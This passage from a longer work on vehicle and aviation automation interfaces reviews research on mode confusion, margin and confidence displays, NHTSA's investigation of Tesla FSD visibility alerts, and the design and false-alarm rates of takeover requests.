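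The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, says in its final report (2012) that at least twice the pilots appear to have responded to the returning warning by raising the nose, after which the warning stopped again.

The BEA did not conclude that this pattern caused the accident. The warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it first stopped for this reason, and neither pilot had mentioned it. The BEA gave several possible reasons why the crew never recognised the stall, including too little training with stall warnings, brief early warnings that might have seemed false, and guidance on the flight display that may have made their actions look correct. It did not list the later stopping and starting among these reasons, but it did recommend a review of how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

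That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The cut-off can't explain the first minute, when the warning worked, but it could have made a later diagnosis harder. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit within seconds of the warning stopping.

The design mistake was using the stall warning's silence to mean both "no stall" and "no valid measurement". A pilot who has just moved the controls will naturally take silence as a sign that the movement helped, so the two states need different signals. Similarly, a car that can no longer measure its distance from the vehicle ahead should not simply stop displaying a collision warning.

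### What drivers think stays on

When a driver brakes or steers in a car with Level 2 automation, it isn't obvious which automated functions stay on. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues presented a series of such scenarios to their 838 respondents, most of them in the United States and Britain. For each one, they asked whether the driver or the car would mainly be steering, keeping the distance and controlling the speed afterwards. They then compared the answers with the owner's manuals of nine makes.

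| What the driver does | Task | Respondents who think it is now the driver's | Makes that switch the function off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Steering | 76.9% | 5 of 9 |
| Brakes | Speed | 87.4% | 9 of 9 |
| Steers | Steering | 93.9% | 5 of 9 |
| Steers | Speed | 46.1% | 0 of 9 |
| Accelerates | Speed | 86.4% | about half |

Participants were also divided about who steers after the driver presses the accelerator. The article's text reports that 55.6% chose the car, but its regression indicates that 55.6% chose the driver; either way, the split is nearly even. Yet fewer than 3% of answers, on average, were "I don't know", so people disagreed without seeming to realize they might be wrong.

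Wrongly thinking that the car is steering is worse than wrongly thinking that it isn't, because it leaves nobody steering. In the opposite case, the driver only feels the car resist slightly as she steers. Braking is the most worrying action, because 23.1% of respondents expected the car to keep steering afterwards, and in five of the nine makes it would not. After a driver steers, the common mistake is to think that speed control has turned off. She may then turn onto a slip road expecting the car to coast and find it speeding up.

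The survey probably overstates the mismatch. Respondents had to say who was "mainly" performing each task, and in many cars the steering function only assists, so they could correctly answer "the driver" while the function was on. They also learned from the introduction that such actions might turn the automation off. Only 284 of them had ever used lane-keeping assistance, so many were guessing about a car they had never driven.

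With Level 3, respondents expected the car to do more. After braking, 48.1% thought it would still steer, and 34.2% said they would not keep their hands on the wheel. They were much clearer about a takeover request, after which over 90% assigned every task to the driver.

### What drivers did on the road

*Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) analyses the Gothenburg test in more detail. The test took place on a public highway at up to 80 km/h. To simulate Level 3 automation, a person hidden in the back seat drove the car, a technique known as Wizard of Oz, while a second person operated the displays. Each participant drove for about 45 minutes and could use both levels.

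Three drivers accidentally switched off Level 2 a total of six times, by braking or by pressing the accelerator for too long. They eventually saw on the display that it was off, but they didn't understand why. "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to," one said. According to Kim's thesis, the display changed silently when a driver braked, so anyone looking at the road got no immediate signal that Level 2 was off.

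Five drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, eleven times in total, although the instructions required them to keep hold of it. Two of these instances looked like deliberate tests, with the driver's hands hovering nearby. In the rest, the drivers may have mistaken Level 2 for Level 3 or carried over a habit. Three other drivers kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3, which is harmless, though one said they were still trying to work out the difference between the two systems.

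Three drivers were unsure which mode they were in after their first takeover from Level 3. Two had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it returned to manual driving.

The study involved only sixteen people and a short drive, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common the errors are among owners. The drivers might also have learned with practice. But the pattern is not unique to this car. In an earlier on-road study by Wilson and colleagues, which the 2025 paper describes, drivers often discovered from the car's speed that the automation was off, for instance because the car failed to slow down. They missed one unintended switch-off even though the car signalled it with a visual cue and a sound. In an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, people who alternated between Levels 2 and 3 made more mode errors than when they had only Level 2.

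Kim concludes that improving the display has limited benefit when the rules for changing mode are confusing. The designer should therefore settle those rules first.

### A mode display for a Level 2 car

The following design is an untested illustration. The display has two labels in a fixed place, one for steering and one for speed, and each shows YOU or CAR. The display has no overall name such as "Assist", because the driver would have to remember which tasks it includes.

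The car has three lasting modes: the driver does both tasks, the car controls only the speed, or the car does both. Separate ON and OFF buttons prevent the universal-remote problem. Pressing ON always gives the car whichever tasks it can currently do, and pressing OFF always returns both to the driver. The driver must still supervise wherever the table lists "car".

| Cause | Signal | Who steers | Who controls speed |
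|---|---|---|---|
| She presses ON and the car detects the lane | Rising tone; both labels change to CAR | Car | Car |
| She presses ON and the car cannot detect the lane | A different tone; "Speed only: no lane markings" | Driver | Car |
| She presses ON and the radar is blocked | Low tone; "Not on: radar blocked" | Driver | Driver |
| The lane markings disappear | Repeated tone and wheel vibration until she steers; "Steer now: no lane markings" | Driver | Car |
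| The lane markings return | "Press ON for steering"; no sound | Driver | Car |
| She turns the wheel while the car is steering | Steering label changes to YOU | Driver, until she stops | Car |
| She stops turning it | Soft tone; steering label returns to CAR | Car | Car |
| She presses the accelerator | Speed label changes to YOU; "Car will not brake" | No change | Driver, until she lets go |
| She releases the accelerator | Soft tone; speed label returns to CAR | No change | Car |
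| She brakes | Falling tone and short wheel vibration; "Off: you braked" | Driver | Driver |
| She presses OFF | Falling tone; "Off: you pressed OFF" | Driver | Driver |
| The radar fails | Repeated tone and wheel vibration until she responds; "Radar failed: steer and control speed" | Driver | Driver |

If the car cannot detect the lane when she stops turning the wheel, the row for disappearing lane markings applies. At the roadworks, an instruction then replaces the grey lane symbol.

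Turning the wheel or pressing the accelerator overrides the car only while the driver does it, just as a Shift key works only while someone holds it down. A driver who forgets that the car has resumed steering will go on steering, which does little harm. Pressing the accelerator never switches anything off, however long the driver holds it, because a rule that a long press did so surprised drivers in Gothenburg. Each message about a switch-off stays on the display until the next change, because those drivers noticed the switch-off late and then could not find out what had caused it.

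Braking was the hardest row to settle. In this design, braking switches off both functions, and the wheel vibrates to alert drivers who expect the car to keep steering. Going by the survey, it would be safer for the car to keep steering, because drivers who misunderstood the rule would then be steering when they didn't need to. But that would create a fourth mode, in which the car only steers, and the car could steer against a driver who brakes and swerves to avoid something. A manufacturer could still reasonably choose to keep the steering on, as four of the nine makes in the survey do.

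The CAR label may encourage drivers to take their hands off the wheel. "CAR: keep watching" might be better, though drivers would have more to read. The label also shows only which tasks the car's software is performing, so the steering label will read CAR even if the car is following a line of old tar.

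## Showing limits and confidence as they change

A mode label doesn't show how close the automation is to its limits. On China Airlines Flight 006, the autopilot could turn the control wheel only about 22.9 degrees to the left. Suppose the cockpit had also had a bar showing how much of that range the autopilot was using. Going by the wheel positions in the NTSB's reconstruction, it would have read as follows:

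| Time | Share of the autopilot's range in use |
|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 31% |
| 10:13:10 | 87% |
| 10:13:43 | 100% |

A warning set at 90% would have sounded some time after 10:13:10, at most 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit. A captain who glanced at the bar twice before then could have seen it climbing and used the rudder before the warning sounded. A continuous display shows a trend as well as a value, so the user can estimate how much time is left.

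Lowering the warning threshold to 30% would also have given the captain more time. But the warning would probably have sounded in ordinary turbulence too, and pilots would have learned to ignore it.

A continuous display only helps if someone looks at it. The control wheel already showed how hard the autopilot was working, and the crew overlooked it. The bar would have been easier to interpret because, unlike the wheel, it marks the limit. But it would still have been one more instrument competing with the airspeed indicator for the crew's attention.

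### Displaying the physical margin

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, applied ecological interface design to a car. Their adaptive cruise control kept a 1.5-second gap to the car ahead. It could brake at no more than 0.28 g (about 2.7 m/s²), less than half the braking assumed in the fog example.

A car can use up that margin quickly. Suppose it is travelling at 120 km/h and closing on a lorry travelling at a steady 80 km/h. To lose the 11.1 m/s difference before the gap closes, it needs a deceleration of at least 11.1² / (2 × distance).

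| Distance when braking starts | Deceleration needed | Share of the system's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.2 m/s² | 45% |
| 30 m | 2.1 m/s² | 75% |
| 22 m | 2.8 m/s² | 102% |

If the car doesn't brake, it goes from the first row to the last in 2.5 seconds.

Seppelt and Lee showed the driver's position relative to the car ahead as a single yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. The shape sank as the time gap shortened, grew taller as the time to collision fell, and grew wider as the closing speed rose. It was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver was catching up with the car ahead or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when the car ahead was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the 1.5-second gap and the braking limit. If the shape crossed the braking lines, the cruise control could not brake any harder.

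They tested it on 24 drivers in a simulator, some with the display and some without. Each driver did four 20-minute drives, two of them with cruise control available. Each of those two included up to 44 failures, which occurred only if the cruise control was on. In heavy traffic, the car ahead braked harder than the system could match. In rain, the radar lost the car ahead for up to about five seconds, and the driver's car sped up towards 55 mph.

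The display helped in traffic. Drivers who had it braked more often during the failures, and in the more severe ones they braked sooner, when the gap was still about 1.5 seconds. They had no collisions, while the drivers without it had five. They were also more likely to switch the system off before the worst braking began. Of the eleven times this happened, nearly all in traffic, nine involved drivers with the display. Across all 163 interventions, though, the proportion that were safe did not differ significantly between the groups.

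The researchers found no significant benefit in rain, partly because most drivers distrusted the system then and turned it off, which left only 46 braking responses to analyse. The display was also flawed because it depended on the same radar that had lost the car ahead, so the shape froze during a failure. The researchers had tried to show the loss of reliability by fading the shape from yellow to grey as the rain got heavier, but they concluded that the fading made the freezing harder to notice.

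This experiment gives some evidence against the common objection that continuous displays distract people. Participants answered spoken questions about restaurants while driving. In rain, those with the display took 2.9 seconds on average to answer, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate. In traffic, the difference was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance.

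The good result in traffic calls for caution for two reasons. First, the researchers told everyone to keep a 1.5-second gap and paid a bonus for doing so. They argue that this did not favour the display because both groups had the same instruction, but only the group with the display had a line on a screen marking 1.5 seconds. Second, they suggest that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but the experiment compared the display only with no display, and nobody received a warning.

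### Displaying the system's confidence

Some limits don't correspond to a distance or speed. For example, a camera-based system may have more difficulty distinguishing a lane marking from a line of old tar. In such cases, a designer can display the system's *confidence*, its estimate of how likely it is to do the task correctly.

| | Physical margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the system needs | Measurements of distance and closing speed, and a known braking limit | An estimate of how often it succeeds in conditions like these |
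| What the driver can check it against | The road | Her experience of the system |
| Which failures it can show | Those in which a measured quantity approaches a known limit | Any that lower the estimate |
| When it misleads | When the sensors are wrong or lose the object | When the estimate is wrong, even if the sensors work |

The physical margin does better on the second row, because a driver can see when a lorry is closer than the display suggests but can't see when the car ought to be 60% sure instead of 95%.

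Some of the best evidence for confidence displays comes from a study of pilots. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Two groups of 15 each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other also saw continual updates of its current confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This last result is the most relevant to recovery, because a pilot who has followed bad advice has to abandon it to recover.

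*Human Automation Coordination*, a University of Toronto master's thesis (Hopkins, 2019), reviews three experiments on cars that compared a display of confidence or uncertainty with no display (Helldin et al., 2013; Beller et al., 2013; Stockert et al., 2015).

| Experiment | Display | Effect on the driver's response | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helldin and colleagues | Seven boxes that emptied as visibility worsened, with a mark at the level where the car could no longer guarantee its performance | Took control significantly faster | Lower |
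| Beller and colleagues | A puzzled face, which appeared 3 seconds before a situation the system was unsure about | Shortest time to collision was 1.1 seconds longer on average | Higher |
| Stockert and colleagues | A bar that turned from green to yellow to red | Braked 4 seconds sooner on average when the automation failed | Higher |

All three displays improved people's responses, but trust fell in one experiment and rose in the other two. A display that calibrates trust can raise or lower it, so a change in trust is a poor measure of whether the display works.

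The experiments also had conflicting results on attention. Helldin's drivers did better at an unrelated task with the display, which Hopkins takes as a sign that they watched the road less. Stockert's drivers did less of their other task. Looking away while all seven boxes are full is sensible if the boxes are accurate, but dangerous otherwise. The puzzled face was closer to a warning because it appeared only when the system was unsure, but it did not ask the driver to take over.

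Adding detail to a display can distract drivers. Hopkins also describes an experiment by Kraft and colleagues (2018) with two displays, each shown on an extra monitor on top of the car's centre console. Drivers were happier with the more complicated one, which had six indicators, but they spent significantly more time looking at it than at the road.

### A reliability display against a takeover request

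Hopkins compared a continuous display with a takeover request after noticing that nobody had done so. Her 36 drivers, who had never used adaptive cruise control or automated lane keeping, each did four drives in a simulated Level 2 car. For two of the drives, 19 drivers had a takeover request and 17 had a reliability display based on Helldin's seven boxes. For the other two, all the drivers had neither.

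The takeover request was a loud beep and a picture of hands on a steering wheel, six seconds before each failure. The reliability display used the same beep at the same moment, but by then its level had been falling for some time:

| Time before the failure | Reliability level |
|---|---|
| 26 s | 5 |
| 20 s | 4 |
| 14 s | 3 |
| 6 s | 2, with a beep |

Some failures were predictable. At a junction, the car followed the line at the edge of the road into a turning lane, a limit Hopkins had explained to the drivers beforehand. In the other failures, the car veered off a straight road for no visible reason.

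Drivers took over better with either display than with none. When the failure was predictable, those with the reliability display also appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly than those with the takeover request. Perhaps the falling level prompted them to look up, and they understood what the drop meant when they saw the junction.

Hopkins points out that the comparison wasn't fair. A failure followed every drop in the level, so the display was a countdown that started about 20 seconds before the takeover request. Her result shows that more notice helps, but not that a realistic reliability display would help as much. On a real road, the level would fall and recover many times without anything going wrong, and drivers might stop reacting to it.

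The display also counted down to the failures that drivers could not predict, which was possible only because Hopkins had scripted them. A real car that could detect 26 seconds in advance that it was going to veer off a straight road could respond in better ways than by showing a countdown.

### Cues for a user who relies too much

Users can ignore a display even when it is accurate, as happened in an online experiment reported in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020). Participants flew a simulated drone over a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the road or inspect a photograph themselves. In good weather, the drone was right 90% of the time. When a thunderstorm began, its accuracy fell to 50%, while people's accuracy stayed at about 86%.

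An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability, but people who had only the indicator hardly changed their behaviour. They inspected 15% of checkpoints themselves before the storm and 22% during it, which was not a significant difference.

The other participants also received a cue when they seemed to be relying on the drone too much. The program gave a cue if a participant chose the drone when a person would do better, and had already done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. There were four kinds of cue.

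| Cue | Manual inspections before the storm | During the storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Cartoon eyes on the drone | 20% | 37% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% |

People given any of the cues did significantly more inspections themselves during the storm than before it, but only the written message produced a significantly higher rate than no cue. People who received the message were also better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them. They were right in 72% of their inspections during the storm, compared with 60% for people with no cue, though the differences between groups on this simpler measure were not significant. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it referred to the choice the person had just made, whereas a triangle is only a general caution.

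People may use a continuous indicator better than the experiment suggests. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints, and the researchers estimated that inspecting all of them manually would have taken 550 seconds, so some of the people who kept using the drone may just have been in a hurry. Participants also never found out whether an inspection had been right, which made it hard to learn what a low reading meant. The analysis covers only 116 of the 194 participants because the other 78 flew off course and ran out of time.

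The method also requires the system to estimate both its own reliability and the user's. Okamura and Yamada could do this because they controlled the weather and chose the photographs. Comparing the two would be harder in a car, and the definition of over-reliance would have to change. A Level 2 driver who leaves automated steering on in light fog may be using it properly, as long as she is watching the road. The cue should therefore depend on both the conditions and where she is looking. For example, if visibility is falling and she has looked down for two seconds, the car could sound a tone and display "Fog: watch the road".

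### When the confidence is wrong

The main weakness of a confidence display is that people may believe it when it is wrong. A system's confidence is *calibrated* if its success rate matches the figure it displays. For example, a car should handle 90% of the kilometres for which it displays 90% without help. Calibrated trust, by contrast, is a property of the driver. If she trusts the car exactly as much as the display suggests, her trust is only as well calibrated as the display.

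To check calibration, an engineer groups cases by stated confidence and counts the successes in each group. In this invented example, the stated confidence is the car's estimate of how likely it is to get through the next kilometre without help.

| Stated confidence | Clear weather | Fog | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8,910 of 9,000 km (99%) | 80 of 100 km (80%) | 8,990 of 9,100 km (98.8%) |
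| 90% | 720 of 800 km (90%) | 70 of 100 km (70%) | 790 of 900 km (87.8%) |
| 60% | 120 of 200 km (60%) | 50 of 100 km (50%) | 170 of 300 km (56.7%) |

In fog, a driver who sees 99% has a one in five chance of having to intervene within the next kilometre, which is twenty times the risk on the display. Fog makes up so little of the total distance that it barely affects the average, so the last column still looks fairly accurate, particularly in the top row, where the stated and observed figures differ by 0.2 percentage points.

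If the car can detect fog, the engineer can correct the figures by displaying 80% wherever the car would have displayed 99%. Otherwise, the engineer can't correct them, and the display will be most misleading when the driver most needs it.

A figure can also be calibrated but useless. The car in the example handled 9,950 of its 10,300 kilometres, or 96.6%. If it always displayed 96.6%, the figure would match its overall record, but the driver would learn nothing about the conditions. McGuirl and Sarter's comparison group, who knew only the aid's overall reliability, were in much the same position.

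*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports another experiment with icing aids, in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with an aid that described the problem, an aid that told them what to do, or no aid. Accurate information from either aid helped. When the information was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially when the aid gave commands. The experiment did not test wrong confidence figures, but a high figure next to wrong advice would presumably make pilots more likely to follow it.

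Before displaying a system's confidence, a designer should check the estimate's accuracy separately in each condition that matters, including rare ones. If a physical margin exists, displaying that is better than displaying confidence. If the system loses the measurement behind either display, it should remove the reading and show why it is missing, because a frozen shape or an old percentage looks like a current reading.

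### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a partial automation system, so the driver has to supervise it. In 2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether that software works and whether it warns drivers in time.

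NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. In March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which a Reuters report in the Malay Mail describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. According to the same report, the investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and NHTSA was looking into six more crashes that might be related.

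NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the first stage, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In some, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

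Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. Tesla also told NHTSA about gaps in its data and labelling, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

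On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The request defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect a degraded state in poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. It also says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer respond properly to hazards, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

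In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied how the change would affect drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene.

The new colour is defensible. Hopkins originally drew the hands on her takeover request in red, but changed them to orange after human factors experts tried the display, because red could suggest that a failure was already in progress. A slightly reduced camera view may not justify a red alert either. Removing the sound is harder to defend, at least for a serious loss of visibility. Hopkins kept her beep, and a driver who is rightly peering into glare or fog can easily miss a silent yellow message. Tesla may have removed the chime because it sounded too often. NHTSA separately asked what Tesla has done to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the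 braking they cause.

The colour and sound matter only if the alert appears in time, however, and NHTSA's main concern is that it may not. Several of its other questions are about this:

- At what confidence value does each alert appear?
- How often does the software correctly detect poor visibility, miss it, or report it when it isn't there?
- How long does the car take to recognise the problem, and then to alert the driver?
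- Which kinds of poor visibility can it not recognise at all?

The answers would show whether the confidence behind the alerts is calibrated in fog, dust and glare, and how much of the time budget is left when the driver first hears or sees an alert. Better wording would not help in the conditions in the last question, because FSD would fail without alerting the driver. A display of its confidence would probably look normal throughout.

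A car that relies only on its cameras to detect when their view is poor has the same problem as Seppelt and Lee's display in the rain, because the warning depends on the degraded sensor. A second type of sensor might provide an independent check. NHTSA has asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to changes in the detection software. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

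Tesla says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, which would make the driver responsible for noticing fog whether or not the car does. In April 2025, it said it had developed a technique, direct photon counting, that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment that month.

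Some of Tesla's publicity makes supervision sound less necessary. NHTSA's letter cites one post in which Tesla said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and another in which its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it "can operate in all conditions". The agency asked whether these statements are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. A driver who believes these claims has little reason to take a yellow message seriously.

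Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer NHTSA's questions. When NHTSA sent them, it was still treating the defect as alleged and had not announced a recall. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further US deaths in crashes where one of the two systems was reportedly on. That alone does not show that poor visibility or a missing alert contributed to these crashes.

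## Warning the user and handing back control

A driver watching a film will not see a margin bar shrink or a confidence reading fall, so the car has to interrupt her. A takeover request must get her attention and then help her choose the right manoeuvre. A loud beep gets her attention well but does not help her choose. Nearly every experiment on the subject measures how quickly drivers react, but a driver can react quickly and still choose the wrong manoeuvre.

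### When to warn, and through which senses

A request to take over has to leave the driver enough time to act, but the earlier it comes, the more likely it is to be a false alarm. Making a late request sound more urgent is a poor substitute for giving the driver more time. *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 96 papers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, describes an experiment in which the time available affected drivers' performance more than the urgency of the request did.

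One way to warn users is to combine signals for several senses. Sound and vibration reach a driver wherever she is looking, while a picture or a few words can tell her more once she looks. In the studies reviewed, people generally reacted faster to combined signals than to a single one, and signals that used sight, sound and touch together worked best. People also found combined signals more annoying. The right kind of vibration depends on the level of automation. For example, a Level 3 driver whose hands are on a tablet won't feel the steering wheel vibrate, but a vibrating seat can alert her.

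There is little direct evidence on how to announce a fault. Only two of the 96 interfaces showed drivers what a sensor failure meant for them and what they had to do about it.

### Warning in stages

Mehrotra and colleagues recommend staged alerts, which begin gently and get stronger if the driver does not respond. They cite experiments in which an early notice led drivers to look at the road and set aside what they were doing before the handover. For Level 2 cars, *Addressing Driver Disengagement and Proper System Use* recommends alerts that escalate in a similar way and engage several senses when a monitoring system detects that the driver has stopped paying attention.

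The AAA Foundation's later experiment seems at first to count against warning drivers in stages. Wang, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation*, divided 54 drivers in a simulator into two groups. One group saw the words "Takeover control" on the dashboard and heard a beep up to about five seconds later. The other received a text message, a picture of the hands or foot they needed to use, and a spoken instruction such as "Takeover steering", all at once.

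| Average takeover time | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first, then a beep | 7.0 s | 3.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Text, picture and voice together | 4.6 s | 2.3 s | 4.9 s |

The second group was faster at every level, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Before running the test, the researchers removed all takeover times above eight seconds so that the data would follow a normal distribution, which left out the slowest drivers.

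At Level 1, drivers given the staged alert braked more sharply after taking over. At Level 3, they looked away from the road more often, about nine times in the fifteen seconds around the event, compared with about seven in the other group. Because the two alerts differed in both timing and wording, the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

The experiment was also a poor test of staged warnings, because a gentle first stage makes sense only while the automation can still drive. Here the automation switched off about two seconds before the first warning, so the gentle stage used up time when nobody was controlling the car.

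A car could also choose the starting stage to suit the driver. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) proposes takeover warnings that adapt to the driver's state. A driver who is already watching the road might need only a soft tone, while one who is asleep needs the strongest signal immediately. The car must detect the driver's state correctly for this to work, and four of the 96 interfaces in the AAA Foundation's review tried to detect it.

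### Reacting quickly and choosing well

*Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) distinguished how quickly drivers react from how well they decide. The 25 participants played Angry Birds on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove at 110 km/h towards a much slower vehicle. The car issued a takeover request 12 seconds before it would have hit that vehicle, as a group of faster cars approached in the left lane. The driver could safely change lanes if the faster cars were 165 metres behind, but had to brake and let them pass if they were 50 metres behind.

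Every request made the seat vibrate. Three of the four interfaces also placed an image on the road ahead, each supporting a different stage of the decision.

| Interface | What the driver saw | What it helped her do |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing extra | Notice the request |
| Sphere | A blue sphere around the slow vehicle | Find the hazard |
| Carpet | A green carpet in the left lane if it was free, or a red barrier if it wasn't | Judge whether changing lanes was safe |
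| Arrow | A green arrow to the left, or a red arrow pointing backwards | Choose between changing lanes and braking |

The images made no significant difference to how soon drivers looked up or began to steer. That makes sense, because the vibration that got their attention was the same each time. But drivers made the right choice more often with the carpet or the arrow than with the sphere or no image. With the arrow, they also changed lanes sooner when the lane was free. Recording only the first reaction would have missed these benefits.

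When the lane was free, the sphere did worse than no image because drivers braked unnecessarily. Perhaps they took it as a sign of danger but didn't know how to respond. The order of the trials may have contributed, though. The two situations strictly alternated with the other three interfaces but not with the sphere, so an observant driver could have guessed which was next with those three.

Greatbatch, Dunn and colleagues (2023) appear to have found the opposite in *Guiding Driver Responses During Manual Takeovers from Automated Vehicles*. In a virtual-reality simulator, their 21 drivers saw either an icon on the dashboard or one of two displays projected in front of them, which showed which lanes were free. They responded in 2.0 seconds with the icon and in 1.6 or 1.7 seconds with the projected displays. With the projected displays, they also kept further from a collision, but they were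 not significantly more likely to choose the right manoeuvre, and their situation awareness did not improve.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Greatbatch and colleagues timed drivers' first substantial movement of the brake or steering wheel, which usually comes after they have decided what to do. Eriksson and colleagues also found that the interface affected how soon drivers braked when they had to. The smaller study estimated the effect on accuracy so imprecisely that the benefit could be zero or very large.

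In the virtual-reality study, drivers who heard "Turn left" or "Turn right" after the tone were not significantly faster or more accurate than those who heard the tone alone.

Images like the carpet and the arrow have a serious limitation during a malfunction, because the car must know that a lane is empty before colouring it green. It may know this if it is handing over because of roadworks, but it may not if a radar has failed. Eriksson and colleagues tested only correct advice, and there are signs that wrong advice would be dangerous. Shortly after the request, drivers with the arrow faced further forward than those without it, possibly because they felt less need to check the left lane. The car should therefore show an arrow only if it can still detect traffic in that lane, and otherwise tell the driver to check.

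### A good request can make drivers wait for it

The designs so far take effect when the request appears. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, covers the seconds before it. At the University of Toronto, 48 drivers used a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping, and could do a word-search task on a screen beside them. Each driver encountered eight developing hazards, such as a line of cars braking behind a tractor. In half of them, the automation could not brake hard enough, so the driver had to step in.

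One group saw only whether the automation was on. A second also had takeover requests and green bars on the road showing how hard the car ahead could brake before the cruise control reached its braking limit. A third had all of this plus a small diagram of the surrounding traffic. The researchers counted how often drivers acted before the hazard was unmistakable, or prepared to act, for example by moving a foot towards the brake.

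| | Automation on or off | Requests and capability | Requests, capability and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated the hazard | In between | Least often | Most often |
| Gap to the car ahead when the driver had to act | Shortest | In between | Longest |
| Trust in the automation | Lowest | Higher | Higher |

Drivers in the second group never acted before the hazard was unmistakable. They looked at the developing hazard later and for less of the time than the others, and spent more time on the word search. A few prepared to act, so they may have seen the problem coming and decided to wait for the request. Even so, the second group kept a longer gap than the first when they had to intervene, because the request worked every time.

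This result is worrying for malfunctions because the second group would have been the least prepared if the request had failed to appear. That group also rated its system as more useful and satisfying than the first group did, so measuring customer satisfaction would not have revealed the problem.

The traffic diagram largely solved this problem in the simulator, where the odds of anticipating a hazard were almost ten times as high as in the second group. But the diagram showed only the vehicles involved in the hazard, so drivers didn't have to pick them out from the rest of the traffic. It also relied on the simulator's perfect data about each vehicle's position. A real car would need reliable data from other vehicles and from the road, and would have to identify the relevant vehicles itself.

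### Why most alerts can be false

Real takeover requests will sometimes be wrong, even if the detector behind them is good. In the following example, all the values are invented. One minute of driving in every 1,000 is dangerous. The detector catches 95% of the dangerous minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes, or about 1,670 hours:

- 100 minutes are dangerous, and the detector catches 95 of them.
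- 99,900 minutes are safe, and it wrongly flags 999 of them.
- The driver gets 1,094 alerts, of which 95 are real. That is about 9%.

A driver would hear roughly two alerts in every three hours of driving, but only one real alert in about 17 hours. The detector gives a false alert in only 1% of safe minutes, but safe minutes are so common that false alerts far outnumber real ones. Learning to ignore the alerts would be a sensible response to that experience.

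One false alarm may do little harm. DEKRA's *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving* describes a test in which people using a Level 3 car received both an unfounded takeover request and a justified one. After each request, they spent more of their time watching the traffic, and the increase was similar for both. But the test reveals little about how drivers would respond after many unfounded requests.

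Drivers complain about false alarms or switch the system off, which puts pressure on designers to make alerts rarer, later or quieter. Tesla's removal of a chime may be an example. Each of these changes has a drawback, as these further invented figures for the same 100,000 minutes illustrate.

| Design | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Dangerous minutes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
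| Original detector | 95 | 999 | 9% | 5 |
| Higher threshold: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 80 | 200 | 29% | 20 |
| Three-second wait for confirmation: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.3% | 95 | 300 | 24% | 5 |
| A second, independent detector must agree | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10 |

Raising the threshold quadruples the number of silent failures. Waiting three seconds for confirmation adds no silent failures, but a car at 120 km/h travels 100 metres in that time. Some of the 95 real alerts would then come too late to be useful but would still be counted as successes in the table.

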